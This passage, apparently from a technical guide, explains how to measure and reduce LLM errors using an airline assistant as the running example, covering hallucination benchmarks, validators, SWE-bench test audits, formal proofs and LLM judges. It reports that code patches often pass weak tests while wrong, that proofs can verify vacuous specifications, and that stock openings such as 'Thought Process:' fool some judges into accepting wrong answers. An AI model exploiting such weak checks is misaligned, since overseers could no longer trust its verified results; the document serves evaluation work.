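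The test questions also go out of date. Hu and colleagues traced 76% of the annotation errors they found to true answers that had changed since the annotation, and another 10% to reference pages that no longer supported the answer. Whoever maintains the airline's test set has to update it whenever the fares change.

### Real sources that do not support the claim

A citation makes an answer look checked, but readers seldom open the source. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) measures how often the cited source supports the claim. The benchmark has 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on coding. A second LLM plays the user and asks two follow-up questions. The tested model must cite a source for its factual claims.

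A judging system built on GPT-5-mini then searches the web, opens the full text of sources, including PDFs, and checks whether each claim's cited source exists and whether it supports the content. A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination. To save money, the researchers checked up to five claims per response, on 100 questions in each of the three text domains. In coding, they instead counted the responses that contained an invented package, function or argument.

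| Hallucination rate | Claude Opus 4.5, no search → search | GPT-5.2 with reasoning, no search → search |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 44.8% → 33.0% | 33.5% → 35.6% |
| Research | 84.0% → 29.6% | 75.3% → 52.6% |
| Medicine | 85.6% → 29.2% | 74.0% → 48.8% |
| Coding | 25.7% → 29.0% | 32.2% → 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% → 30.2% | 53.8% → 38.2% |

The averages count individual claims in the text domains but whole responses in coding. In the three text domains alone, search cut Claude Opus 4.5's rate from about 71% of claims to 31%. Search helped a lot in research and medicine, but it didn't help GPT-5.2 in law or Claude Opus 4.5 in coding.

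Search removed most invented sources. On the research questions, the share of Claude Opus 4.5's claims with a bad reference fell from 38.6% to 7.0%. The share with unsupported content fell from 83.9% to 29.5%, and these claims made up nearly all the remaining hallucinations. Checking whether each cited work exists would therefore catch at most about a quarter of Opus 4.5's remaining hallucinations, and only an eighth of GPT-5.2's.

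Fan and colleagues illustrate the problem with a claim that the questions in the SimpleQA benchmark cover "time-sensitive knowledge". The claim cites the right paper, so only someone who had read it would notice that the benchmark actually requires answers that do not change over time.

Part of the cause is that the tested models could not directly open PDF files from the links they retrieved, so they often cited papers without access to the full text. An application that supplies the complete document might do much better. The choice of source also affects the rate. Claude cited more encyclopedia-type pages and GPT more research papers, which may explain some of the gap between them.

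The 30% figure needs three qualifications before anyone applies it to a product:

- An unsupported claim can still be true. For a legal brief it is a failure anyway, because the reader relies on the citation, but a customer asking about baggage may not care.
- The judge is imperfect. It matched the consensus of two human annotators on 97% of decisions about whether a source existed and 88% of decisions about content. That comparison covered just over 120 claims, all from research questions, and the two people agreed with each other on content only 92.5% of the time.
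- The models date from late 2025, and newer ones may do considerably better. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that the error rate on the search part of its FACTS benchmark fell by 55% between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, a single generation.

In the domains that require citations, the error rate rose as conversations got longer. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a first answer reappeared later, consistent with what Sinha and colleagues found when they planted errors in earlier turns. In coding, the error rate fell over the conversation as the requests became narrower. Tests that use only single questions would miss both effects.

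### Why short questions give much better figures

Search seems to nearly solve SimpleQA. GPT-5 answered 49% of the questions correctly without search in the abstention experiment described earlier, while Fan and colleagues cite 95.1% accuracy for GPT-5 with reasoning and web search. About 3% of the benchmark's answers are probably wrong, so the model's true error rate may be closer to 2% than 5%.

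Much of the contrast with HalluHard comes from where the answers appear. Some web page usually states the answer to a short factual question outright, often in the few lines that a search engine displays. HalluHard's questions require explanations whose details may appear only deep inside a document. Half of its research questions come from papers with 5 to 30 citations, which few other pages discuss.

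An answer is also more likely to contain an error the more claims it makes, just as an agent is more likely to make an error the more steps it takes. If 95% of claims are right and errors are independent, only about 60% of ten-claim answers are entirely right. A builder should therefore state whether an error rate is per claim or per answer.

In a separate experiment with short questions, Fan and colleagues asked models about obscure artworks and papers, some real and some invented. The models declined to answer more often when the item was invented and tended to guess when it was real but little known. The researchers suspect that a few traces in the training text are enough to encourage a guess. An airline that tests its assistant with a made-up ticket type will therefore overestimate the assistant's reliability. Questions about a real but rarely sold ticket would be a harder and more realistic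 test.

### Measurements in law and medicine

In the best-known test of commercial retrieval products, published in 2025, Magesh, Surani and colleagues at Stanford assessed leading legal research tools. The tools hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time, according to the figures repeated in *LLM Hallucinations Proven Impossible to Fully Eliminate* (Voss, 2026). The result is now mainly of historical interest because both the models and the products have changed.

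HalluHard takes 200 of its 250 legal questions from the Stanford study. With web search, the two models in the table hallucinated on 33% and 36% of legal claims. Comparing these rates with the Stanford study's can't show whether the tools have improved, because HalluHard counts claims rather than answers and tested general-purpose models on the open web, without a legal publisher's database. A law firm choosing a product today would have to test it on the firm's own questions.

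Hospitals have a harder version of the collection problem, because one patient's record can contain hundreds of notes. In an August 2026 preprint, Bodanki, Capone and colleagues evaluated Epic IP Insights, a summary tool in Epic's patient record software. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) gives the main results. The tool produced 706 summaries across seven hospitals. The researchers built an automatic detector that split summaries into single facts and compared each fact with the record. It flagged 11.79% of 40,452 facts in 671 summaries, or about seven of the 60 facts in a typical summary.

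Yesil Science describes the flagged facts as fabricated, which is too strong. Physicians checked five summaries and agreed with the detector on 96.95% of facts. If all the disagreements were false alarms, the true rate would be about 9%, and if all were misses, about 15%. Five summaries are too few to rule out a larger detector error. The figures also do not measure how many flagged facts could have harmed a patient.

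The tool used an average of 5.8% of the available notes. That may be partly deliberate, as many notes repeat each other. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* describes an earlier Epic tool at UC San Diego Health that read only three kinds of note and had a combined limit of 8,192 tokens (word fragments) for input and output. A hallucination rate doesn't measure what a summary misses because notes went unread. If an allergy is mentioned only in an unread note, the summary can be dangerous even if every sentence in it is correct.

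Either the selection or the writing also seems unstable. When the researchers generated summaries a second time, only 37.9% of 385 pairs had the same meaning, so two doctors opening the same record could read different histories.

Error rates are much lower when the model receives a short source in full, as in the LLM-written clinical notes that Asgari and colleagues studied. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that 1.47% of the 12,999 sentences clinicians annotated in that study contained hallucinations, and that the omission rate was 3.45%. Clinicians considered 44% of the hallucinations serious enough to affect diagnosis or treatment. The comparison with 11.79% is loose because one study counts sentences and the other counts facts, and the models differ. Still, the lower rate fits the idea that finding and selecting material causes a large share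 of the errors.

Complaints from users are a poor substitute for such measurements, because a drop in complaints may only mean that people have stopped reporting errors. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (2025) describes a retrieval assistant at a European university hospital that grew from 28 pilot users to 1,028. Users gave less feedback after the pilot even though use had expanded, and the researchers recommend automated monitoring as well.

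### Where retrieval alone can meet a target

A company might tolerate one wrong answer in 20 from an internal search assistant, because employees can open the document and a mistake wastes a few minutes. Retrieval alone can probably meet that target for short factual questions. The SimpleQA result just meets it, even if every answer marked wrong was wrong.

The airline's limit of 1 in 100 for harmless errors is harder. A small, current collection with one clear passage for each question is much easier to answer from than the open web, so the assistant may well meet the limit. The SimpleQA result can't confirm this because faults in the benchmark itself are more common than the errors the airline would need to count. The airline has to run the test on its own questions and documents.

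With retrieval alone, error rates remain far above 1 in 100 for long answers with citations, summaries of large records and questions on which sources conflict. The measured rates are 12% to 30% or more, so newer models would have to reduce them at least tenfold. Keeping a whole document free of errors requires an even lower error rate per fact. If errors are independent, no more than about one fact in 6,000 could be wrong for 99 in 100 summaries of 60 facts to contain no error.

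The airline allowed 1 in 14,000 answers to contain an error about fares that cost a customer money. If retrieval reduces wrong answers to 2% and all of them are of this kind, the checks that follow can let through only about 1 in 280 of them to stay within that limit.

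## Adding checks by fixed rules, tests and proofs

Even a validator that applies its rule without error usually accepts some wrong outputs, because an output can be wrong without breaking the rule. For example, software that checks only whether a quoted fare exists will accept a real fare for the wrong ticket. Builders therefore need to know which wrong outputs each validator accepts. Validators range from format rules, which establish very little, to machine-checked proofs, which can cover every possible input.

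### Formats, ranges and lookups

Suppose a customer paid €180 for a ticket with a €76 cancellation fee, so the refund is €104. The airline has its assistant fill in a record with the booking number, the amount and the number of the fare rule, and the model writes €140. Four simple validators could test this record:

- A format rule, or schema, requires the amount to be a number with two decimal places, so "140.00" passes. The rule guarantees that other software can read the record, but not that the value is right.
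- A range rule requires the refund to lie between zero and the price paid. It would stop €1,040 but not €140.
- An arithmetic rule subtracts the fee from the price in the booking database, gets €104 and rejects the answer. But if the airline had cancelled the flight itself and owed the full €180, the same rule would wrongly accept €104.
- A lookup tests whether the fare rule exists. It would accept a real rule for another type of ticket, so the software should instead look up which rule belongs to this booking and compare.

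Citation lookups have the same weakness. They miss the most common fault in answers to HalluHard's research questions, which is citing a real source that does not support the claim.

Rules this simple can still be useful in demanding settings. *Validating ETCS Data with the B Mathematical Language* (Lecomte and Germain, 2026) describes a pipeline for validating railway data at the French company CLEARSY. Trains under the European Train Control System (ETCS) read data from balises, which are transmitters fixed to the track. Claude drafted rules for this data, people reviewed them, and a solver checks the data against them. One rule requires balises in the same group to be at least 5 metres apart, another requires speed limits to be positive, and a third requires every link between balise groups to point to a group that exists.

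The team tested 42 rules on a dataset with planted errors. Seven rules reported violations, all of which matched planted errors, 28 passed, and seven had nothing in the dataset to check. The solver reports that last result separately. This is worth copying because a validator that can only return "pass" or "fail" may count missing data as a pass. The test doesn't measure the false acceptance rate for real errors, since the team chose the errors itself.

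The pipeline's coverage is also limited. The team extracted 147 rules from the railway specifications. Software can check 43 of them from the track data alone, and the team has written 22 of those, or 15% of all 147. Another 60 rules cover engineering guidelines and internal consistency. The solver is certified for verifying software up to SIL 4, the strictest safety integrity level, but the certification does not cover the rules it applies, so a mistaken rule would still let errors through.

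### Symbolic validators and the Blocksworld study

A symbolic validator works through a plan step by step under formal rules, checking that each action is allowed and that the plan reaches its goal. In *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?*, Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023) compared one such validator, VAL, with GPT-4 as a checker of GPT-4's own plans. GPT-4 wrote plans for 100 random problems in Blocksworld, a puzzle about rearranging stacks of blocks. When the checker rejected a plan, GPT-4 revised it, for up to 15 rounds.

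The table assumes that the system withholds any plan that the check has not accepted.

| | Valid plans delivered | Invalid plans delivered | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| First plan, no check | 40 | 60 | 0 |
| Revision with GPT-4 as judge | 54 | 38 | 8 |
| Revision with VAL | 88 | 0 | 12 |

With VAL as the judge, the residual error rate is zero and the answer rate is 88%. When GPT-4 judges its own plans instead, it accepts 38 of the 45 invalid final plans and rejects one of the 55 valid ones, so 41% of delivered plans are invalid.

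The figure of 38 out of 45 overstates how often GPT-4 accepted an invalid plan when first shown one. The researchers scored only the final plan for each problem, and the process stopped as soon as the judge accepted a plan. With an average of 3.48 rounds per problem, GPT-4 must have rejected about 250 earlier plans that the figure leaves out. The result therefore reflects the combined effect of judging and retries, whereas an exact validator would reject every invalid plan regardless of the number of retries.

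Most of the benefit came from a correct verdict on whether the plan was valid. On 50 of the problems, GPT-4 produced valid plans for 74% when VAL gave only that verdict, and for 86% when VAL also identified the first error. The difference is six problems, too few to be sure that the extra detail helped.

GPT-4 is now far behind the best models, so the percentages are out of date. VAL's guarantee does not depend on the model, but it covers only the encoded rules. In *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility*, Samani and Atkeson (2026) distinguish a plan's validity, which a validator can check directly, from its success, which is known only once a robot carries it out. A valid plan can still fail if a block slips out of the gripper.

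### Checking while the model reasons

Some checks can run before the answer is finished. In *Catch It Where It Happens* by Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer (2026), software checks each equation as a model writes it by substituting numbers for the variables and comparing the two sides. If they differ, the software deletes whatever the model wrote after the faulty line, adds a note giving the two values, and lets the model continue. It does this at most three times per question. Each check takes about 25 milliseconds on an ordinary processor.

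The researchers ran three small open-weight models five times on each of 2,700 mathematics problems. Accuracy rose from 62.4% to 68.0% for the best model, from 45.2% to 48.2% for the second, and from 23.4% to 24.8% for the weakest, while the models wrote only 6–7% more text. The gain came from answers in which the software had found a faulty equation, and accuracy on the others hardly changed.

This improves the model's work but does not make the final answer safe to deliver, because the best of the three was still wrong 32% of the time. The software checks each equation without reference to the question, so it misses a misread problem, an unsuitable method or a correct calculation from a false premise. An airline could use the same technique to recompute each line of a price breakdown, but it would still need to check that the breakdown belongs to the right booking.

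### How often code that passes its tests is still wrong

A test suite runs a program on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. A program that passes works on those inputs but may still fail on others. Two audits in 2026 measured the consequences of this limit on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues in Python projects. An agent writes a patch (a change to the code), which counts as resolving the issue if it passes hidden tests from the project's developers.

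*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) strengthened the tests and reran 11,041 patches from 30 leading agents. All the patches had passed the original tests, but the stronger tests rejected 2,184 of them, or about 20%. In one issue, the code had to pass a database password to another program, which accepts only text. The original test used the password "secret", so 25 patches passed even though they would fail if someone stored the password as a number.

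Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Proof*, had a model write new tests to look for differences between each passing patch from Claude Opus 4.8 and the developers' own fix. It found some in 134 of 425 passing patches, or 32%. (The 26.8% in the paper is a share of all 500 tasks.)

These percentages are residual error rates. We can also use the published scores to estimate the original tests' false acceptance rate, if we assume that every patch that failed those tests was wrong. TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code scored highest among the agents in Yu and colleagues' audit.

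| | TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the original tests | 394 | 425 |
| Passed, but the audit rejected it | 83 | 134 |
| Failed the original tests | 106 | 75 |
| Residual error rate | 21% | 32% |
| False acceptance rate | 44% | 64% |

So roughly half of the wrong patches passed the developers' tests. The two columns can't be used to compare the agents, because the audits used different methods. Both audits also judge patches against the developers' fix, although a patch can differ from it in a case that the issue never mentioned. Yu and colleagues checked their new tests by hand and corrected those that were too strict, which affected 53 of the 500 tasks. The 64% has no similar correction and is probably too high.

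Yu and colleagues also examined 100 of the rejected patches. The logic was wrong in 47, and another 35 fixed the main case but missed others. An earlier audit, *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025), traced 36.4% of the patches that were certainly wrong to faulty extra changes. A builder could reduce such errors with another exact validator that rejects any patch that changes files outside an agreed list, though it would also reject some good ones.

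Yu and colleagues' method for strengthening tests is also useful outside benchmarks. They first had a model write new tests, which exposed at least one wrong patch on 190 tasks. Adding tests for lines of code that no test had run raised this only to 198. A much larger increase, to 251, came from having a model write plausible but wrong patches that passed every existing test, then writing tests to reject them. The method needs a known correct solution, which a builder usually lacks for new work but often has for past requests.

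### Machine-checked proofs

A proof can cover inputs that tests miss. Someone writes a specification, usually a precondition (what the program may assume about its input) and a postcondition (what must be true of its output). A verifier accepts the program only with a proof that every input satisfying the precondition leads to an output satisfying the postcondition. The language Dafny does much of the proving automatically, while in Lean a person or a model usually writes the proof and a small program checks it.

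Proofs suit LLMs well. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a model hallucinates a proof, because the checker will reject any invalid proof and make the model try again. The false acceptance rate for proofs is therefore practically zero, as long as the checker itself has no faults.

LLMs have also greatly reduced the work of writing proofs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, work that used to take experts years. In the process, Claude found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) puts the size of the result at 180 million lines.

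The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that feeds large numbers of generated inputs to open-source software to make it crash. This testing tries only some inputs, whereas the proofs cover all inputs under 64 MB. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs establish that 239 test programs end normally, without a crash, memory error or failed internal check. The proofs apply to a model of a RISC-V processor running Linux, and only to the parts of each library that the test programs reach.

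This is a strong guarantee against a common route of attack, but it doesn't guarantee that the libraries produce correct results. For example, an image library that swapped red and blue in every picture could still satisfy it.

Anyone relying on a proof should also check its assumptions. In Lean, a developer can declare a statement an axiom, and the checker then accepts it without proof. The Ethereum Foundation examined a claim of formal verification for SP1, a system for proving that a program ran correctly. Some of the assumptions the Foundation lists are standard, such as a correct translation of the official RISC-V specification, but others are less usual, including the consistency of memory and the correctness of certain lookup tables.

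### Who checks the specification

A verifier checks a program against its written specification, which may not describe what anyone wanted. In an example from *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026), a program should return the largest number in a list, but its postcondition requires only that the result is not negative. A program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 therefore passes verification.

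Vempaty and colleagues also rebuilt an earlier system that writes Dafny programs, using Claude Opus 4.7. Dafny accepted 99.1% of its programs on HumanEval, a set of simple coding tasks, but only 5.3% of the accepted programs had any postcondition. The example the system gives the model has none, and its tests are statements that Dafny assumes while verifying and checks only when the program runs. Passing verification therefore mostly meant that a program was well formed and would finish.

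Their own system requires a postcondition tied to a separate specification, but 11% of its verified programs on one set of Rust tasks and 15% on a harder set still failed hidden tests. The published figures for the harder set imply that about 630 of 6,870 attempts produced a verified program (an answer rate of about 9%) and that 535 of those passed (a residual error rate of 15%).

Ma and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 85% of the SWE-bench issues unaided and about 95% when given a correct formal specification. Part of that gain came from the specification showing which functions to change. When the model had to write the specification itself, it did no better than it had unaided.

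In a separate test of specification writing, only 56% of the model's specifications passed an audit by other LLMs. The most common fault, found in 42.5% of the specifications, was that they covered only part of the required behaviour, though the part they covered was mostly right.

A specification can also be too strict. *VERINA* (2025), a benchmark for verified code, includes a case in which the model's precondition required a number k to be smaller than the count of distinct elements in a list, although k could also equal it. A proof under that precondition doesn't cover inputs where the two are equal, which users may well send.

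Expert review catches only some of these faults. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) used three AI systems to help audit CLEVER, a benchmark of verified programs in Lean. They found arguably wrong reference specifications in 80 of 161 entries, all of which CLEVER's creators had accepted. Some of the disagreements may come from defensible readings of a vague task, but such a task needs clarifying before anyone proves anything about it.

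Several methods make the review less dependent on careful reading:

- Try the specification on known wrong programs. Ma and colleagues require it to reject the code from before the fix, as well as copies of the correct code with small planted errors.
- Turn the postcondition into a test and give it right and wrong outputs. A single wrong answer, 0 for the list 5, 3, 7, exposes the faulty rule for the largest number.
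- Compare it with an independent version. When Claude wrote a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 2026, Anthropic used software to confirm that the theorem's statement matched the one in Mathlib, an existing library of mathematics.
- Have somebody other than the author review it. CLEARSY already required this for rules written by its engineers, and now applies it to rules written by Claude.

The last method needs someone who knows what the application is for, because no software can compare a specification with intentions that nobody has written down. At the airline, that is probably the person responsible for fares, working with whoever wrote the rule. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to specifications and models. Their company sells verification, so they have a commercial interest in this view,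 but the measurements by Ma and colleagues support it.

### Translating text into logic

Some products apply the same idea to ordinary language. Amazon's automated reasoning checks, for example, translate a policy document into logical rules and each answer into logical statements, then use a solver to test whether the answer agrees with the rules. The solver's step is exact, but either translation can be wrong.

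An airline might have the policy "Saver tickets are refundable within 24 hours of purchase, unless the flight leaves within seven days." If the translation drops the exception, the solver will always approve wrong answers about flights that leave tomorrow, because the rule itself is wrong. Incomplete specifications like this were the fault that Ma and colleagues found most often.

The 56% figure is a reason for caution about translation, but it doesn't predict how well a model would translate a fare policy. Software issues are vaguer than fare rules and often involve several functions. The airline also translates its policy only once and can have an expert check every rule. Translating answers is harder to control, because it is done anew for each customer and nobody reviews the result. If a customer bought the ticket 30 hours ago but the translation records 20, the solver approves a refund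 that the policy excludes.

A useful accuracy figure for such a product therefore has to cover every step from text to verdict. The airline could collect real answers, have staff mark them right or wrong, and count how many wrong ones the system approves. It should also count the answers the system could not translate.

### Splitting off the parts that have an exact answer

Most language tasks have no exact validator. For example, no rule can decide whether a summary is fair or an explanation is clear. Verification requires a property to verify, a point Wayne (2026) makes about TLA+, a language for specifying software designs, in *What TLA+ can and can't check*.

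But many answers contain parts that do have an exact test. The airline's assistant might write, "You can cancel your saver ticket until 6 p.m. today and get €104 back. I'm sorry your plans have changed." The ticket type, the deadline and the amount all have a correct value in a database or a formula. The builder can separate them from the rest in four steps:

1. List every kind of statement in past answers that could cost a customer money.
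2. For each one, find the database entry or calculation that determines the right value.
3. Have the model put these values in separate fields, and compare each field with its source.
4. Build the sentences containing them from a fixed template, so that the model cannot write "until 6 p.m. tomorrow" after the field has passed.

It is often better to have other software calculate a value than to have the model produce it. If the model selects only the booking and the type of request, the booking system can calculate the refund. The model can then no longer miscalculate the refund, but it can still choose the wrong type of request, for example by treating a question about changing a flight as a cancellation.

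The method also works for other kinds of text. In a legal brief, software can check that each cited case exists and that each quotation appears word for word in its source. The same quotation check would have caught the fabricated quotation in the Deloitte report. In a medical summary, software can compare doses and dates with the record. These checks can't determine whether a cited case supports the argument or whether the summary leaves out something important.

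Exact checks on parts of an answer can remove most errors and still leave too many to meet a strict target. Suppose 2% of the airline's answers contain a costly error, and the checks catch the nine in ten of these that give a wrong amount, deadline or ticket type. The rest have correct values but mislead in the free text, perhaps by implying that a second passenger will also get a refund. About 1 answer in 500 would still contain a costly error. To reach the airline's limit of 1 in 14,000, further checks would have to catch all but about 1 in 28 of the remaining errors.

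## Adding checks by a second language model

After the exact checks, about 1 in 500 of the airline's answers may still contain a costly error in the free text. A second language model can check that text, but to meet the airline's limit it must accept no more than about 1 in 28 of these wrong answers, a false acceptance rate of 3.6%. Published rates for model judges range from zero to more than 50%, depending on the design, the task and the prompt.

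### Four designs

Suppose the assistant writes, "Your ticket is refundable, and so is your daughter's", but the daughter's ticket is not. A builder could try to catch this in four ways:

- A judge with a rubric receives the question, the answer and a list of criteria, such as "promises nothing about a ticket the assistant has not looked up". It returns a verdict or a score.
- A claim checker splits the answer into single statements and compares each with a source, here the booking record. The statement about the daughter's ticket would fail.
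- In self-review, the model that wrote the answer reads it again and revises it.
- A trained scorer is a model that developers have trained on labelled answers to produce a number. The builder sets the threshold an answer must reach. Raising it lowers false acceptance and increases false rejection.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of automatic checkers used in training, points out that a better judge corrects wrong verdicts but not a badly written rubric. Stricter wording may not help much either. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a judge that gave 4 out of 5 to code that silently discarded every error, and praised this as defensive. Four rounds of rewriting the judge's instructions brought no improvement. Making the judge write its reasons before the score raised exact agreement with the reference scores from 42.6% to 51.9% of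 54 code directories. That is only five more directories, and a model had produced most of the reference scores, but the change is easy to make.

Splitting an answer into claims helps because, as *CLAIR-Fin* (2026) explains, an unsupported figure can go unnoticed in an otherwise well-supported text. Each claim has to make sense on its own. When *CREDENCE* (2026) splits a sentence about Einstein's theory and his Nobel Prize, the second half begins with "He", so the software replaces the pronoun with "Einstein". In the airline's case, "so is your daughter's" has to become "The daughter's ticket is refundable."

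The checker also needs more verdicts than true and false. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) uses four (supported, irrelevant, unverifiable and non-factual) and counts only "supported" as support. A demanding application should do the same. The checker can still accept an answer that contains only true statements but leaves out something important, such as a refund deadline.

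### When judging is easier than answering

Checking an answer is easier than writing one when the checking model is given information that the first model had to find or work out. For example, comparing one sentence with one fare rule takes less skill than finding the right rule among hundreds.

Without a source or a reference answer, the judge often has to solve the problem itself. In *Variation in Verification* (2025), judges recognised fewer right answers as problems got harder. A major cause was that the judge had reached a faulty solution. Gupta and Joshi cite a judge that, without reference answers, rejected 0.6% of right answers on the easiest quarter of problems and 49.0% on the hardest quarter. The share of wrong answers the judge caught fell from 68% to 17% as the model writing them got stronger, probably because a strong model's mistakes look more plausible.

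Proofs in ordinary language are an intermediate case, because the judge can follow an argument it might not have found. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with human graders on olympiad-level problems. It measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of right proofs accepted and the share of wrong ones rejected, so guessing scores 50%. The small open-weight Qwen3.5-35B scored 76.6%, and the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 87.7%. A much smaller model can therefore be a useful judge, but even the best one made too many errors to meet a strict reliability target.

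The judges typically missed errors by repeating a flawed step as if it were sound or by filling a gap with an argument that the proof did not contain. One of the researchers' prompts makes use of this gap-filling by telling the judge to repair the proof, then reject it if the repair was substantial. A model's error rate also depends heavily on its prompt. A strict step-by-step prompt lowered GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by 27.3%, mainly because the model rejected correct proofs.

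### Measured error rates

*An Agentic AI Framework with Large Language Models and Chain-of-Thought* (Zhang, Niyato and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the lowest false acceptance rates. GPT-5.6 Luna turned a description of a drone scheduling problem into mathematical formulas, step by step. A second instance of the same model, with its own instructions, search tools and memory, checked each step and returned the ones it rejected. Over six complete runs, the checker accepted 1 of the 34 invalid steps (2.9%) and rejected 4 of the 39 valid ones (10.3%).

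Most of the false rejections came from requirements that were not in the request, such as more detailed units. The false acceptance was more serious because the formulas allowed a computing task to count as finished before it had received the service it needed. That error carried through to the final result, so 1 wrong step among the 36 accepted made one of the six finished formulations wrong.

A rate of 2.9% would barely meet the airline's requirement, but it was measured on only 34 invalid steps, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1% to 15%. The true uncertainty is larger, because every step came from the same scheduling problem and some were repeated attempts. A false rejection rate of 10.3% would also block about 200 of the airline's correct answers a day.

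Three other sources cover different kinds of checking:

- Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, analysed published verdicts from eight LLM judges on Llama-3.1-70B's answers to MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. The rates below are for one judge picked at random.
- *VerifierBench* (2026) had 19 models write programs to check the work of agents.
- *FinVerBench* (2026) gave models financial statements, some with planted errors.

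| Check | Wrong accepted | Right rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduling formulas, same model as writer (Zhang and colleagues) | 2.9% | 10.3% |
| MATH-500, one of eight judges (Iyengar) | 50.7% | 6.9% |
| MATH-500, another judge (Gupta and Joshi) | 33.6% | 16.2% |
| Medical rubrics, weak judge (Gupta and Joshi) | 10.3% | 6.8% |
| Science rubrics, weak judge (Gupta and Joshi) | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| Mathematics, trained scorer AceMath-7B-RM (Gupta and Joshi) | 2.0% | 39.2% |
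| Checking programs written by 19 models (*VerifierBench*) | 3.7–20.8% | 29.8–78.9% |
| Financial statements, Claude Sonnet 4 (*FinVerBench*) | 0 of 62 | 0 of 43 |

Gupta and Joshi conclude that judges which read and comment on an answer usually err towards accepting, but the table contains exceptions. The programs in *VerifierBench* were much more likely to reject valid work than to accept invalid work. Other models raised false alarms on 20.9% to 83.7% of the clean financial statements. They usually did the arithmetic correctly, but treated lines missing from a simplified statement as evidence of an accounting error. The checklist in their prompt may have encouraged this.

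Claude Sonnet 4 caught all 62 errors, which is encouraging but still compatible with a false acceptance rate of nearly 5%. The errors were also planted, which can make them easier to find than natural ones. In *HALLMARK* (2026), a test of models that check citations, two models caught 87% to 94% of the fakes made by altering real references, but only 72% to 73% of those written by an LLM.

Judges do much worse when the prompt doesn't tell them what to compare. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Alharbi (2026) planted 145 errors in 55 research papers and asked two open-weight models to review them. The models found 12.1% of the errors. Telling them to check specific things, such as whether the numbers in the abstract matched the results, raised this to 22.2%. Both models are old, so newer ones should find more, but the instruction is worth copying.

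### A model reviewing its own work

Self-review is the cheapest design because it needs no second model. It is called intrinsic self-correction when the model receives no outside information. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) warns that if a model improves its answers using search results or test outcomes, this does not show that it can find its mistakes on its own.

Models often overlook errors because the text is their own. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) cites a study by Tsui of errors that models correct in someone else's text but not in their own. This "blind spot" averaged 64.5% across 14 open-weight models. None were reasoning models, so the figure may be lower for current models. A simple precaution is to show the answer to a new session as text from elsewhere, much as Zhang and colleagues did with their separate checker.

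Better models may not solve the problem. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) cites a finding that stronger models correct a smaller share of their own errors than weaker ones do, apparently because their remaining errors are deeper.

Research cited in *SAFE* (2026) suggests that the main difficulty is finding the mistake, so *SAFE* has a separate model check each reasoning step against evidence. Outside feedback helps for the same reason. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), a large model asked to improve flawed answers resolved 70% of the problems on its own and 89% with a user's feedback. A small model resolved 26% on its own and 53% with feedback.

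Self-review can also spoil right answers. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) describes research that counts corrected errors and preserved right answers separately. If p is the accuracy before review, c the share of wrong answers corrected and d the share of right answers spoiled, then

accuracy after review = p(1 − d) + (1 − p)c

If an application is already 98% accurate, a second model that corrects half the errors raises accuracy by one percentage point. If it also makes just over 1% of the right answers wrong, that gain is cancelled. At this level of accuracy, it is safer to let the second model accept or reject answers than to let it rewrite them. Any rewritten answer has to go through all the checks again.

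### Measuring both rates on one's own task

The builder can estimate both rates from answers that the application has actually produced:

1. Run the judge on a large random sample of answers, with the exact model and prompt that will go into service. Count missing or unreadable verdicts separately, and treat them as rejections.
2. Have people who know the subject mark answers right or wrong without seeing the verdicts.
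3. Calculate the two rates by comparing the verdicts with the marks.

Sampling accepted and rejected answers separately saves work because wrong answers are rare. Suppose the judge accepts 9,100 of 10,000 answers and rejects 900. Staff mark 600 of the accepted answers and find 3 wrong, which implies about 46 wrong answers in the whole accepted group. They mark 300 of the rejected answers and find 60 wrong, which implies about 180 in the whole rejected group. The judge therefore accepted an estimated 46 of 226 wrong answers, a false acceptance rate of 20%, and rejected an estimated 720 of 9,774 correct answers, a false rejection rate of 7%.

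The first estimate depends on three answers, so the true rate could plausibly be between 5% and 42%. To show with 95% confidence that it meets the airline's 3.6% requirement, the judge would have to reject about 83 wrong answers without missing any. The assistant makes one error in 500 answers, so collecting that many would take three weeks of traffic, and staff would have to find them. The airline will probably have to add errors from harder questions or earlier versions of the assistant, even though the judge may catch these more easily.

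A judge should be tested on cases that were not used to adjust its prompt. Wahi tuned a judge to 80% exact agreement on 15 code directories, but it reached only 51.9% on the full set of 54. The test should also include empty and meaningless answers. Gupta and Joshi report that single symbols and stock openings such as "Thought Process:" led Llama-3-70B to accept wrong responses 80.6% of the time, compared with 6.0% for OpenAI's o1.

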